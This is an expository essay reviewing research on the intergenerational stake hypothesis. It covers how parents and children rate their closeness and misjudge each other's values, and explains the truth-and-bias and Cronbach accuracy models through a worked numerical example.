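Harwood writes that Giarrusso, Stallings and Bengtson based the justification motive on exchange theory, which treats a relationship as something people put resources into and expect a return from. The 1995 volume includes two critical commentaries after their chapter. Alice Rossi, a sociologist of the family, wrote "Wanted: Alternative Theory and Analysis Modes", which Harwood cites when he asks whether material investment and rational exchange are the right tools for understanding the effect. Victor Marshall wrote "A Finding in Search of an Interpretation". Giarrusso, Bengtson and three colleagues replied to Rossi in the same book, but the dispute could hardly be settled by studying only parents and their biological children, because in most such families the parents have invested heavily, want their line to continue and are a generation older,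 all at once.

Comparing grandparents with parents separates these conditions. Grandparents usually put much less into raising a child than parents do, so on the exchange account they should overrate closeness less. Harwood surveyed 135 American college students and one grandparent of each. The grandparents rated emotional closeness at 4.32 out of 5 and the students at 4.04, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, well within the range that the European surveys found for parents. The comparison is rough because no parents took part, and the students chose which grandparent to write about. Still, the results show no sign of the weaker effect that the exchange account implies.

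Stepparents provide a stricter test, since the continuity and justification motives should both be weaker in them. Yet van Houdt and colleagues found that stepparents also rated the relationship higher than their stepchildren did, by 0.29 points for stepmothers and 0.25 for stepfathers, compared with 0.20 for married biological mothers. The stepmothers' gap was partly due to their stepchildren's low ratings, which left more room on the scale for a stepmother's rating to be higher than lower. Even after allowing for this, the researchers did not find a smaller tendency among stepparents than among biological parents.

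Among biological parents, the tendency to give higher ratings than their children was stronger in fathers than in mothers. This is a further difficulty for the justification motive, which would suggest the opposite. After the same kind of adjustment, a father was 2.4 times as likely to give a higher rating than his child as to give a lower one, while a mother was 1.75 times as likely.

We could save the hypothesis by saying that stepparents have a stake too, since they have every reason to hope that their stepchildren like them. But if everyone who wants a relationship to be close has a stake in it, the hypothesis no longer explains what is special about parents. Harwood comes close to this problem when he reports that grandchildren more often described the relationship as active, with a lot of help or guidance, than their grandparents did (43 pairs against 24). He takes this as support for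 the hypothesis because grandparents want more involvement than they get, but the opposite result would surely have counted as support too.

### Other explanations

The fathers may have had lower standards. When people say how close a relationship is, they compare it with how close they think such relationships ought to be. A man born in the 1940s whose own father rarely spoke to him may think that a weekly telephone call makes him very close to his daughter. She may expect more of a father and rate the relationship as only reasonably close. Van Houdt and colleagues suggest this explanation because fathers stood out only in relation to daughters, and only among parents over 60. They did not ask anyone about standards, so their explanation remains a guess.

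People's standards can also affect how they report events. Harwood suggests that a student might say he helped his grandmother after doing it once, while she would say so only if he helped regularly. This would explain why grandchildren saw a more active relationship than grandparents did, without assuming that the grandparents wanted more attention.

Parents might also give the answer that seems proper, because admitting that they are not close is more embarrassing for a mother than for her son. In Mandemakers and Dykstra's Dutch data, parents who felt strongly that parents should support their grown children reported more advice and more telephone contact than their children did. A sense of duty had no such effect on the children's reports. But a strong sense of duty may also come from a wish for continuity, as the two researchers point out, so this result does not separate the explanations.

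A wish to look good to the interviewer is unlikely to be the main reason parents rate the relationship more favourably than their children do. People tend to present themselves better to an interviewer than on paper. In the German survey, the children spoke to an interviewer and the parents filled in a form, which should have raised the children's ratings and narrowed the gap, yet that survey produced the largest gap of the three. In the Dutch survey, some parents were interviewed and others filled in a form, and the interviewed parents reported more than their children on some questions and less on others. However, parents can also want to look good on paper, or to themselves.

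Age is harder to rule out as an explanation. If people judge all their relationships more kindly as they grow older, then parents, grandparents and stepparents will all rate the relationship more favourably than the younger person does, even without a generational stake. Age would also explain why Lynott and Roberts found that the middle generation was kinder in its ratings than its children and less kind than its parents. It cannot explain why people rate their children as more important than their parents, since the same person gave both ratings at the same age, but those ratings measure importance rather than closeness. Harwood proposed a good test, which is to compare older and younger siblings, because they can differ in age without either having raised the other.

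Parents can also have more of these relationships than their children do. A mother of five has five such relationships, while each of her children has two, or a few more with stepparents. If a survey asks her about her children in general, or lets her choose one, she may describe the child she gets on with best, while the children who respond include the others. This could produce a large difference between the generations even if every parent and child agreed perfectly about their own relationship. It cannot be the main explanation in the Dutch and German surveys, which matched each parent's answer to a particular child, though comparisons with their other children may still affect parents' ratings.

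Finally, parents may know less about the relationship than their children do. A son knows what he has kept from his mother, while she can judge only by what he lets her see. If that is why she rates the relationship as closer than he does, she should also overestimate his rating.

### A higher rating need not be a mistake

Spalding and Carpenter (2019), in *Examining the Intergenerational Stake Hypothesis in Grandparent–Grandchild Dyads*, checked this expectation in 79 pairs. Each grandparent and grandchild rated the relationship and then predicted the other's ratings. The grandparents again felt closer on average than their grandchildren did, but they predicted their grandchildren's closeness ratings quite accurately.

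Suppose a grandmother rates her closeness to her grandson at 5, he rates his closeness to her at 4, and she predicts that he will say 4. She feels closer to him than he does to her, and she knows it. Her correct prediction counts against the explanation that she doesn't know how he feels. It also counts against a simple form of the generational stake, in which her hopes make her see more affection than there is, because she should then have overestimated his affection too.

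The study was small, and grandparents may find it easier than parents to accept that they matter less to the young than the young matter to them. In 39 of the 79 pairs, the two ratings of closeness appeared to contradict the hypothesis, which is not surprising because the hypothesis is about averages. Most of the Dutch parents and stepparents also gave a rating no higher than the child's.

Whether a higher rating could be a mistake depends partly on the question. The German survey and Harwood asked people how close they felt. Van Houdt and colleagues asked how close the relationship was, which sounds like a single fact that parent and child should report alike. But nobody has an independent measure of that closeness, and these surveys have none for help or contact either.

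In the American study of 1965, closeness between parents and children was only weakly related to agreement between them. Parents who see the relationship as closer therefore may not see their children's values as more like their own, and ratings of closeness cannot show how well a mother knows her son's values.

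## Who misjudges the other's values, and in which direction?

Researchers have tested the claims about values by asking parents and children to report their own values and guess each other's. The results give some support to the claim that parents assume too much agreement. They mostly contradict the claim that children exaggerate the differences, because children usually assumed too much agreement too.

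### The studies cited for the hypothesis

The result that best fits Bengtson and Kuypers's hypothesis comes from a 1975 study by the psychologist Richard Lerner and his colleagues. They compared the attitudes of late adolescents and their parents with the attitudes each group attributed to the other. Later writers usually cite the study as finding that the young overestimated the differences and their parents underestimated them. That would match both halves of the hypothesis, but the support is not strong because later studies did not consistently find the same thing.

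In 1980, Alan Acock and Bengtson published another study that writers often link with the hypothesis, using 466 triads of mother, father and child from Los Angeles. They asked "Where is the reality of the generation gap?", a question that Vaterlaus, Jones and Tulane (2015) quote with approval in *Perceived differences in knowledge about interactive technology*. Acock and Bengtson concluded that the reality of the gap lies in what young people believe about their parents. The parents' actual attitudes had little direct bearing on their children's attitudes. Those were predicted well by "what their children think they think", a phrase quoted by Ojeda and Hatemi (2015) in *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification*.

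We cannot tell from Acock and Bengtson's best-known result whether young people overstated or understated how much they differed from their parents. Suppose that students assume their parents agree with them, so radical students say their parents are fairly radical and conservative students say theirs are conservative. The students' own attitudes will then correlate closely with the ones they attribute to their parents. All of them could also place their parents a step too far to the right, and the correlation would be the same. *Value attributions and value transmission between parents and children* (Whitbeck and Gecas, 1988) has the same limitation. It found that the values the generations attributed to each other correlated more strongly than their actual values did.

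### Do parents assume too much agreement?

Religion is a good test of how well parents know their children's values, because parents and children differ over it. In the spring of 2019, Pew Research Center surveyed 1,811 American pairs of a parent and a teenager aged 13 to 17. Religion was very important to 43% of the parents but only 24% of the teenagers. Each was also asked how important religion was to the other, and 68% of parents and 73% of teenagers guessed correctly. Of the parents who guessed wrong, 69% overestimated how important religion was to their teenager, according to Trust Magazine's *Teens, Parents, and Religion* (2021).

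About 22% of all the parents thought religion mattered more to their teenager than the teenager said, and about 10% thought it mattered less. Parents were more religious than their teenagers on average, so most of those who guessed too high probably thought the child's view was closer to their own than it really was. This is what Bengtson and Kuypers expected of parents.

Some of the imbalance may come from the scale. If a boy says religion is not at all important to him, his mother can only err by guessing too high, and the more teenagers are near the bottom of the scale, the more errors will be in that direction, even if parents guess at random. Teenagers also keep things from their parents. About half said they did not share all of their parent's religious beliefs, and a third of these, or roughly one teenager in six, said the parent didn't know. A father who doesn't know that his daughter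 has doubts will overestimate her faith whether or not he wants it to continue. The number of wrong guesses may also be too low, because parents answered first and then passed the survey to the teenager, and some may have stayed in the room even though Pew Research Center encouraged them to let the teenager answer alone.

The thesis *The attribution and transmission of parent-youth attitudes during the launching stage* is the main evidence on the other side. On average, the parents overestimated the differences between their own attitudes and their children's. The author picked undergraduates at random from Virginia Tech, mailed questionnaires to 398 triads and received complete replies from 70% of them. The questionnaires measured eight attitudes with several questions each.

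The reason is unclear. These parents' children had recently left for university, and the parents may have filled in what they didn't know from what they had heard about students in general. This guess would explain why they erred in the opposite direction to the parents of 2019, whose teenagers still lived with them.

Stattin and Kim (2018), in *Both parents and adolescents project their own values*, had 518 parent-adolescent pairs rate how important various humanistic, environmental and achievement values were to themselves and to the other person. With such data, parents are projecting if, among those whose children gave the same rating, parents who rate a value higher for themselves also guess higher for their child. They are accurate to the extent that, among parents who gave the same rating for themselves, guesses rise with the children's actual ratings. Stattin and Kim found substantial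 projection and low accuracy in both parents and adolescents.

In *Parents' perceptions of their adolescent children's personal values*, Barni (2016) studied 325 Italian triads. She compared parents' guesses about their adolescent's values with the adolescent's own values, the parent's own values, and the parent's socialization values, meaning the values the parent wanted the child to hold. The guesses reflected a mixture of the adolescent's own values and the parent's socialization values. How much of each they reflected depended on whether the parent was a mother or a father and whether the child was a son or a daughter.

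Parents' hopes for a child usually resemble their own values, so a study that does not ask about hopes may mistake their influence for projection. But a man who has spent his life chasing promotions may want his son to care less about success than he did. If he projects his own values, he will overestimate his son's ambition. If he sees what he hopes for, he will underestimate it and so overstate the difference between them. Barni's result is close to the motive that Bengtson and Kuypers had in mind, since parents who want something to come of their investment believe that it is happening. However, such parents will not necessarily see the child as more like themselves.

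### Do children exaggerate the differences?

There is more evidence on children, and most of it counts against the hypothesis. For example, in the 1973 study *Assumed Attitude Similarity and Perceived Intrafamilial Communication and Understanding*, college students gave their own attitudes on a range of issues and guessed their parents', and the researchers then wrote to the parents for their actual opinions. Both sons and daughters tended to assume more similarity than there was. Those who assumed the most similarity also tended to say that they and their parents communicated well and understood each other.

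Richard Niemi reported a similar tendency in 1974 from the study of the high school class of 1965. Boonen, Quintelier and Hooghe (2015) write in *The Difference Between Self-reported and Perceived Survey Measures* that 90% of the students reported their parent's vote correctly. When students were wrong, 69% of the errors were toward their own preference. That is about 7% of all students, compared with 3% who erred the other way.

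These numbers look small partly because, with only two candidates, students who preferred the same one as their parent could not overestimate agreement. If a quarter of the students differed from their parent, 28% of that quarter mistakenly thought they agreed, while only about 4% of the rest mistakenly thought they differed.

Boonen and colleagues studied a harder case. In 2012, they surveyed 14- and 15-year-olds from 61 schools in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, and had complete answers from 2,085 triads of an adolescent and two parents. Everyone said which of eight parties they would vote for in a Belgian parliamentary election, and the adolescents also said which one they thought each parent would choose.

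| Who would vote for the same party | Adolescents who thought so | Families in which it was true |
|---|---|---|
| Adolescent and mother | 63.0% | 42.9% |
| Adolescent and father | 63.5% | 37.5% |
| All three | 53.3% | 27.7% |

More than half of the adolescents thought both parents shared their party, but the true share was about half that. Some adolescents whose parents both shared their party didn't know it, so only about 21% of the whole sample correctly believed that both parents did.

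Adolescents more often wrongly assumed that they shared a parent's party than that they didn't, which is the opposite of what we would expect if children exaggerated differences. In the whole sample, about 29% wrongly assumed that they agreed with their mother and 9% wrongly assumed that they disagreed. For fathers, the figures were about 33% and 7%. Of the adolescents who had a different party from their mother, 51.5% thought they had the same one. Of those who had the same party, 21.6% thought they had a different one.

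Adolescents can make this mistake without a motive. If a girl doesn't know how her mother votes, her own party is a reasonable guess, because children tend to resemble their parents. If every adolescent in the Flemish study had named their own party, they would have been right for 43% of the mothers and 38% of the fathers. Their actual guesses were only slightly better, at 47% and 43%. Even the adolescents who realised that their mother voted differently from them seem to have named her party only about half the time.

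Most fifteen-year-olds have never voted and may not think much about parties, but Ojeda and Hatemi used two American surveys with older children. The first, from 1988, included 4,963 mother-child pairs and 3,466 father-child pairs. The second, from 2006 and 2008, included 2,048 mother-child pairs. Between 30% and 33% of the children were wrong about which party their parent supported, and in each comparison about 61% of these children had attributed their own party to the parent.

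If children in the later survey had guessed wrong at random, that figure would have been at most about a quarter. The possible answers were Republican, Democrat and independent. A wrong guess could match the child's own party only if the child's party differed from the mother's, which was true of at most half of the children. Even those children had two wrong answers to choose from, only one of which was their own party.

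A rough comparison using Ojeda and Hatemi's figures suggests that children overestimate how often they share their mother's party. In the 1988 survey, 65% thought they had the same party as their mother. Actual agreement was at most 58%, even counting every child who mistakenly thought they differed from her. In the later survey, 69% thought they agreed, and at most 62% did.

The two researchers think children first form a belief about a parent's party and then decide whether to adopt it, so a son might become a Democrat because he wrongly thinks his mother is one. Stattin and Kim instead think the son starts from his own values and assumes his mother shares them. Both probably happen, and researchers can't tell which came first from a survey that records the son's party and his belief about his mother's at a single point in time. The order doesn't matter for the claim about children, because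 in both cases the son wrongly believes that he and his mother agree.

Ojeda and Hatemi also describe a child who fits Bengtson and Kuypers's account much better. He has Republican parents, thinks they are Democrats, and becomes a Republican to be different from them. Such children must exist, but there can't be many. Only about 12% or 13% of the children in the two surveys were wrong about the parent's party and also rejected the party they attributed to the parent. Many of those children will not have happened to choose the parent's real party.

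The Pew Research Center survey is less clear about teenagers than about parents. Of the teenagers who guessed wrong, 55% thought religion mattered less to the parent than it did. Since teenagers were less religious than parents, this leans slightly towards assuming too much agreement. But 43% of the parents had given the highest answer, which teenagers could not overestimate, so the limit of the scale could easily explain the result. The teenager interviewed for the *Trust Magazine* article overestimated his mother's answer, and he also assumed too much agreement. He called religion very important and expected her to do the same, but she said it was only fairly important to her.

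*Personal values and involvement in problem behaviors among Bahamian early adolescents* cites work by Cashmore and Goodnow, who also found high perceived agreement between parents and adolescents but low actual agreement. *Why Some Adolescents Are Open To Their Parents’ Political Communication* reviews studies of social and political views and concludes that parents and adolescents agree moderately at most, except on political party. Studies that rely on what adolescents believe about their parents report more agreement.

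The following table puts the main results side by side.

| Study | Subject | Who erred, and which way |
|---|---|---|
| Lerner and colleagues | Attitudes | Children overstated the differences, parents understated them |
| *Assumed Attitude Similarity and Perceived Intrafamilial Communication and Understanding* | Attitudes on various issues | Children understated the differences |
| Niemi | Parent's vote | The few children who erred mostly assumed agreement |
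| *The attribution and transmission of parent-youth attitudes during the launching stage* | Eight attitudes | Parents overstated the differences, children were about right on average |
| Boonen and colleagues | Choice among eight parties | Children assumed too much agreement |
| Ojeda and Hatemi | Parent's party | Children assumed too much agreement |
| Stattin and Kim | Humanistic, environmental and achievement values | Both sides projected their own values |
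| Pew Research Center | Importance of religion | Parents mostly guessed too high, children slightly more often too low |

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as an error. A question about parties can show whether a daughter knows that she and her father differ, but not whether she exaggerates how much. Suppose she votes for the Greens and he votes for the Christian Democrats, but she thinks he votes for the radical right. In the Flemish figures on agreement, she counts as an adolescent who correctly recognised a difference, although she greatly overestimates it. Studies of party choice are therefore poorly suited to detecting the exaggeration that Bengtson and Kuypers described.

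Attitude scales can detect it because they measure how far apart two people are. This could help explain why Lerner's result stands out, but it is not enough by itself, because the students in the 1983 thesis also answered attitude scales and did not generally misperceive their parents. The college students of 1973 guessed their parents' attitudes on various issues and overestimated how similar those attitudes were to their own.

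The 1983 thesis compared averages, which could reveal only a directional bias, because large errors in opposite directions would have cancelled out. Its finding that students did not generally misperceive their parents may therefore be compatible with Stattin and Kim's finding that adolescents perceive their parents' values with low accuracy.

A correlation can also mislead in the opposite way, by hiding differences that people do see. Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues (2018), in *The Perception of Family, City, and Country Values is often Biased*, asked 210 German students to rate ten kinds of value from 1 to 6, once for themselves and once for their family. The students rated stimulation, meaning an exciting and varied life, at 4.67 for themselves and 3.85 for their family, a difference of three-quarters of a standard deviation. They also thought their family cared less than they did about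 independent thought and more about conformity. They saw practically no difference on tradition and security.

Yet the students' ratings of themselves and their families correlated at .43 to .70, depending on the value. Hanel and colleagues did not survey the families, so the students may have been right about them. But the example shows that people can project their own values onto others and still rate the others' values too low on average, so evidence of projection does not rule out the exaggeration that the hypothesis attributes to children.

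The direction of the error must also depend on the subject. Most people have some idea of how the old and the young differ over drugs or sex, and a student who has never discussed marijuana with his father may guess what a typical man of that age would say. If the father is more tolerant than that, the student will exaggerate the difference. A daughter guessing which of eight Flemish parties her mother supports has no such stereotype to rely on, so she is more likely to start from her own choice. Children would then overstate differences on the issues for which the generation gap was famous and understate them elsewhere. This explanation fits the pattern reasonably well, but none of these studies tested it directly.

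Children also guess a parent's view more accurately when it is more visible. Niemi's students guessed correctly about 90% of the time and the Flemish adolescents less than half the time. The students' greater age and the number of parties explain part of the difference, but American parents in the 1960s had probably also made their vote plainer. In the Flemish study, each additional point on a scale from 0 to 10 for how likely the parent was to vote for the chosen party raised the odds of a correct guess by about 20%. Each correct answer the adolescent gave to four political knowledge questions raised the odds by about the same amount. The less knowledgeable adolescents were more likely to think that the whole family agreed, even though their families agreed slightly less.

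Adolescents who said they talked about politics with their parents also guessed better, particularly about their fathers. But their reports may not be reliable, since parents and adolescents often disagree about how much they talk. Stattin, Russo and Kim (2021), in *Projection Bias and Youth's and Parents' Perceptions of Their Joint Political Discussions*, examined whether young people who report a lot of discussion are mainly reporting their own interest in politics. If they are, interest rather than conversation may make them better judges.

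Ojeda and Hatemi found that children perceived their parents' party more accurately when the parents shared one, although agreement between parents made no clear difference in Flanders. *Parenting and adolescents' accuracy in perceiving parental values* (2003) found a similar pattern for broader values among 547 Israelis aged 16 to 18, who guessed which values their parents wanted them to hold. They were more accurate when their parents agreed with each other and when they saw their parents as warm and responsive. They were less accurate when they saw conflict over values or had indifferent or autocratic parents. Warmth went with accuracy in this study, whereas the American students of 1973 who felt well understood tended to assume too much agreement. This may be because the Israeli adolescents were guessing what their parents wanted of them, which warm parents presumably explain, while the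 American students were guessing what their parents themselves thought.

The evidence gives little support to the most promising defence of the claim about children, which is that they exaggerate the differences only when they are older. Fifteen-year-olds may not yet see themselves as separate from their parents, and the exaggeration might start when they leave home. But the children in Ojeda and Hatemi's earlier survey were between 16 and 82, and those in the later one between 18 and 37, according to the American Sociological Association's *More Than Half of ‘Children’ Misperceive or Reject Parents’ Political Party Affiliations*. They mistakenly attributed their own party to their parents about as often in both surveys. Young people may still exaggerate the differences for a few years around the age of twenty, as Lerner's late adolescents apparently did, and surveys that combine all ages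 would miss it. However, the college students of 1973 and 1983 were about that age and did not exaggerate the differences.

### Is it about parents and children at all?

People make the same mistake about others who are not their children. Ginosar Yaari, Katsoty and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with 2,225 participants for *Wishful Perceiving*, in which one person described someone close to them and that person described themselves. People tended to see their own values in the other person, even after the researchers controlled for the values that person reported. Parents and children did this, and so did spouses, romantic partners and friends. Because friends do it too, we don't need a stake in the next generation to explain why parents do it.

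Ginosar Yaari and colleagues also found some evidence that the tendency is stronger in better relationships, much as the students in 1973 assumed more similarity when they felt well understood. Parents rate their relationship with their children as closer than the children do, so they might also assume more agreement, simply because people assume more agreement with those they feel close to. The Pew Research Center figures fit this explanation, since parents' errors leaned towards agreement more heavily than teenagers' did, but the 1983 thesis does not.

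If this is correct, the hypothesis is right that children see more of a difference than their parents do, but wrong that children exaggerate it. A son who sees more of a difference than his mother does may well think that only she is out of touch, although he underestimates the difference too.

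## How can a child overstate both difference and similarity?

The German students who thought their families cared less than they did about an exciting life also tended to attribute their own values to those families. The same guesses can contain both errors, because claims that children overstate the difference are usually about an average, while claims that they overstate the similarity are often about a correlation.

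### The truth-and-bias model

In 2011 the social psychologists Tessa West and David Kenny published a statistical model that keeps these two kinds of error apart. They treated a judgement as something that the truth pulls one way while other influences, such as the judge's own position, pull it another. For children who guess their parents' values, a simple version is:

guess = average placement + accuracy × (parent's own score − parents' average) + projection × (child's own score − children's average) + error

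The average placement is the mean of all the children's guesses, and the directional bias is that mean minus the parents' real average. Accuracy is how many points guesses rise for each extra point in the parent's real score, and projection is how many points they rise for each extra point in the child's own score, with the other score held constant. Accuracy is 1 if guesses rise point for point with parents' real scores and 0 if they don't change with them. The error is the part of a guess that these terms don't explain, such as the effect of a misremembered remark.

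Researchers estimate these numbers by running a regression on the whole sample. If each child makes only one guess, the numbers apply to the sample and not to any particular child. Nobody can tell from a single wrong guess whether a daughter was projecting or had misheard her mother.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose parents and children each have a score for conservatism from 0 to 100. Parents average 60 and children 50, both with a standard deviation of 10, and the scores of parents and their own children correlate at .30. Each child guesses the parent's score, and the guesses follow this equation, in which the error has a variance of 25 and is unrelated to anyone's views:

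guess = 65 + 0.3 × (parent − 60) + 0.5 × (child − 50) + error

The average guess is 65, so the average difference the children perceive is 65 − 50 = 15 points. The true difference is 10 points, so the children overstate it by half.

To find the perceived correlation, we need the covariance between the guesses and the children's own scores, and the standard deviation of the guesses. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so the covariance between parents' and children's scores is .30 × 10 × 10 = 30.

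- Covariance of guesses with children's scores: 0.3 × 30 + 0.5 × 100 = 59
- Variance of guesses: 0.3² × 100 + 0.5² × 100 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 30 + 25 = 68
- Standard deviation of guesses: √68 ≈ 8.25
- Correlation of guesses with children's scores: 59 ÷ (10 × 8.25) ≈ .72

The children therefore perceive a correlation of .72 where the real one is .30. If they placed their parents at 60 on average instead of 65, the directional bias would disappear, but the perceived correlation would still be .72. If they stopped projecting, the perceived correlation would fall to about .15, but the average perceived difference would still be 15.

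Individual children in this sample make quite different mistakes. The table leaves out random error, and a positive difference means the parent is more conservative.

| Child's score | Parent's score | Actual difference | Child's guess | Perceived difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 10 | 65 | 15 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 70 | 10 |
| 40 | 70 | 30 | 63 | 23 |
| 60 | 50 | −10 | 67 | 7 |

The child who scores 40 is 30 points from her parent but thinks she is 23 points away, so she understates the difference even though the group as a whole overstates it. The child in the last row is more conservative than his parent but thinks he is less conservative. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a fifth of the children are more conservative than their parents, but fewer than 2% think they are.

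Psychologists have also fitted the model to couples. *Accuracy and bias in the perceptions of partner's negative emotions* examined whether people noticed how their partner's feelings changed from one half-minute of a discussion to the next, and *Are you tired of "us?"* examined how well people judged their partner's boredom with the relationship. In both studies, the researchers subtracted the partners' average from all the ratings, including the perceiver's own. The constant in the equation then equals the directional bias if perceivers and partners have the same average, which they must when both members of every couple judge each other.

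Copying this step can mislead because parents and children often have different averages. In the invented example, measuring the children's scores from the parents' average of 60 would give a constant of 10, twice the real directional bias of 5. That constant would be the bias of a child as conservative as the average parent, and most of the children are less conservative.

### What a single score hides

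Lee Cronbach, an American educational psychologist, saw the underlying problem more than half a century before West and Kenny. Psychologists of his time measured "empathy" by asking one person to fill in a questionnaire as another person would and then counting the errors. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, showed that such a score mixes several abilities and habits. He developed this technical report into a better-known article the following year. Suppose a teacher predicts how each of her pupils will answer twenty questions. By his analysis, her score has four components:

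- Elevation: whether her predictions are too high or too low overall.
- Differential elevation: whether she knows which pupils tend to give higher answers.
- Stereotype accuracy: whether she knows which questions tend to get higher answers.
- Differential accuracy: whether she knows which pupils stand out on a particular question.

A teacher with excellent stereotype accuracy may understand pupils in general and know nothing about any one of them.

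The same problem arises with a single scale. In the invented example, the typical error in a child's guess (the root of the average squared error) is about 10 points. Children would have the same typical error if they all answered 60, knowing nothing about what set their own parents apart, or if they knew perfectly how their parents compared with others but placed every parent exactly 10 points too high.

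A score for perceived difference can be just as misleading. The children overstate the average difference between their own scores and their parents', and understate how much it varies from family to family. Its standard deviation is 7.1 points in their guesses of their parents' scores and 11.8 in reality. These two errors nearly cancel in the typical difference, which is 16.6 points based on the guesses and 15.5 in reality. A researcher who compared only the typical differences would wrongly conclude that the children had judged the difference almost correctly.

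Combined scores can also produce spurious findings. Cronbach criticised two researchers who had reported many correlations between "empathy" and "projection". Their empathy and projection scores shared some components, so the two would have been correlated even if everyone had answered at random.

Cronbach tried out his method on eight candidates for jobs as interviewers, who had interviewed each other and predicted each other's answers to eight questions. Differential accuracy was fairly consistent from question to question, with a reliability of .73, which looks like evidence of a stable skill. But the ability to tell who would score higher had a reliability of only .18, while how much each candidate assumed that people differ had a reliability of .79. Cronbach acknowledged that eight people are too few to show how common this is, but their results show how a consistent habit of assuming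 that people differ a lot or a little can be mistaken for skill at judging them.

### When projection is sensible

Projection counts as a bias in West and Kenny's model, but a person with little evidence can often guess more accurately by projecting. Cronbach worked out a related rule for how much a judge should distinguish between people. The spread of the judge's estimates should equal the real spread multiplied by the correlation between the estimates and the truth.

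Suppose that pupils' IQs have a standard deviation of 16 and a teacher's estimates correlate with them at .40. If her estimates vary as much as the real IQs do, her typical error will be about 17.5 points. If she gave every pupil the average instead, her error would be 16. Her error is smallest, at 14.7, when her estimates have a standard deviation of 6.4. Her knowledge of the pupils therefore helps only if she keeps her estimates close enough to the average. Cronbach concluded that a poorly informed teacher should mostly teach to the typical pupil, contrary to the advice teachers were getting.

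A child's own views are also weak evidence about a parent. In the invented example, a boy who knew the two averages and the correlation of .30, but nothing about his father, should guess that his father's score is 60 + 0.3 × (his own score − 50). His projection would then be 0.3, which is the right amount.

If he does know something about his father, he should project less, because his own views then add less to what he knows. When the two generations have the same spread, the projection that minimizes error is the real correlation multiplied by (1 − accuracy). For the children in the example, that is 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.21, so their projection of 0.5 is more than twice the ideal amount. Without the directional bias, their typical error would be 8.8 points, only slightly more than the 8.3 they would get with the ideal projection.

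The sensible amount of projection also depends on the subject. The American parents and students of 1965 resembled each other far more in party identification than in warmth towards big business. A student who had never heard his father mention either subject therefore had good reason to assume they shared a party, but very little reason to assume they agreed about big business. A positive projection coefficient does not by itself prove wishful thinking or any other motive. To show that people project too much, researchers have to compare the coefficient with the real correlation between parents' and children's views, and with how much else the guessers know.

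### What the stake hypothesis requires

Bengtson and Kuypers claimed that children exaggerate the difference, but they wrote forty years before the model existed and did not say which of its terms their claim would correspond to. The claim can be read in two ways, which predict different coefficients.

Overstating difference might mean only that children as a group place their parents too far from themselves. In the invented example, that requires placing parents above 60 on average, which the children do. They can also project heavily, so a strong correlation between their own values and their guesses about their parents does not count against this reading.

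It might instead mean that each child exaggerates the difference from their own parent. This is closer to the motive in the theory, since a son who wants to be his own person wants to differ from his own father and mother. Suppose every child enlarges the real difference by half. A girl who scores 50 and whose mother scores 60 guesses 65, and a girl who scores 60 and whose mother scores 50 guesses 45. The average guess across the sample is still 65, as in the worked example. But the accuracy coefficient is now 1.5, because the guesses exaggerate the real differences among parents, and the projection coefficient is −0.5, because the more conservative children place their parents further to the left. The perceived correlation drops to about −.03. Stattin and Kim's adolescents do not fit this reading, because they projected their own values substantially.

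When parents guess their children's positions, the roles in the equation are reversed. Accuracy refers to the child's real position and projection to the parent's own. If parents understate the difference, they should place their children above 50 on average, towards their own average of 60. For example, if every parent sees only half the real difference, the average guess will be 55 and the accuracy and projection coefficients will both be 0.5.

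We would also see this if parents had no stake and started from their own views without adjusting enough. The direction of the parents' error can therefore show that the hypothesis is wrong, but it is weak evidence that the parents' investment is the cause. Barni came closer to testing the motive, because she separated the effects of the parent's hopes for the child from those of the parent's own values.

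Children who project their own views onto their parents and adjust too little should understate the average difference between them. If they project and still overstate it, something else, such as a stereotype of older people, must be pushing their guesses away from their own views.

### Coefficients from Swedish families

Stattin and colleagues applied similar reasoning to 2010 data from 1,050 pairs of parents and adolescents in the Swedish city of Örebro. The adolescents were 13 or 16. Parents and adolescents each reported how interested they were in politics and how often they discussed politics and the news with each other. A person's own interest might colour their report of these discussions, much as their own values might colour a guess about the other person's values.

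People who were interested in politics reported many more discussions. In a model that allowed for measurement error, people's own interest and background characteristics, such as sex and parental education, accounted for 54% of the variation in adolescents' reports and 68% in parents' reports. The researchers did not include the other person's report as a predictor, so their model has no accuracy coefficient. They estimated only how far the two reports still agreed after allowing for everyone's interest, and that agreement was low.

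The published correlations are enough to estimate a rough version of the truth-and-bias equation, using the other person's report as a proxy for the truth. The coefficients in the table are in standard deviations and are not corrected for measurement error.

| Who reported the discussions | Coefficient for own political interest | Coefficient for the other's report |
|---|---|---|
| 13-year-olds | .49 | .11 |
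| Parents of 13-year-olds | .41 | .09 |
| 16-year-olds | .56 | .13 |
| Parents of 16-year-olds | .41 | .21 |

In every row, a person's own interest predicts their report of the conversations at least twice as well as the other person's report does. Stattin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the analysis with reports from one or two years later. They call this projection, though interest may also lead to more discussion. A girl who follows the news will bring it up at dinner, so her report of frequent discussions may be correct. Comparing her report with her father's only partly deals with this problem, because his memory depends on his own interest. Checking her report against his inaccurate one makes her look less accurate than she is.

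They also conclude that politically interested adolescents overrate their parents' interest in politics. That is plausible, but they never asked the adolescents how interested their parents were.

The same survey shows that averages and correlations can vary independently in real families. Parents and adolescents rated how much the parents encouraged the adolescent's interest in politics, for instance by suggesting things to read, on a scale from 1 to 5. Parents of 13-year-olds averaged 3.05 and the 13-year-olds 2.68. Among the 16-year-olds the gap was much wider, with parents at 3.08 and adolescents at 2.43. Yet the correlation between parents' and adolescents' ratings was almost the same, .25 at age 13 and .28 at age 16.

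## How should the actual difference between two people's values be measured?

The truth-and-bias equation requires a true score for each parent and child, as does any claim that one of them has misjudged the other. Researchers normally take that score from a questionnaire. But the measured difference between a mother and son depends on which of her values researchers compare with his and how they score the answers, so the same family can look close in one study and far apart in another.

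### Schwartz's ten values

Many studies of parents and children use a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. He distinguished ten basic values by the goal behind each and arranged them in a circle, with compatible goals side by side and conflicting goals opposite each other. People who care a lot about tradition, for instance, tend to care less about stimulation, because pursuing novelty disrupts custom.

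Schwartz also sorted the values into broader groups that oppose each other. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (tradition, conformity and security), and self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) is opposite self-enhancement (power and achievement). Hedonism falls between openness to change and self-enhancement.

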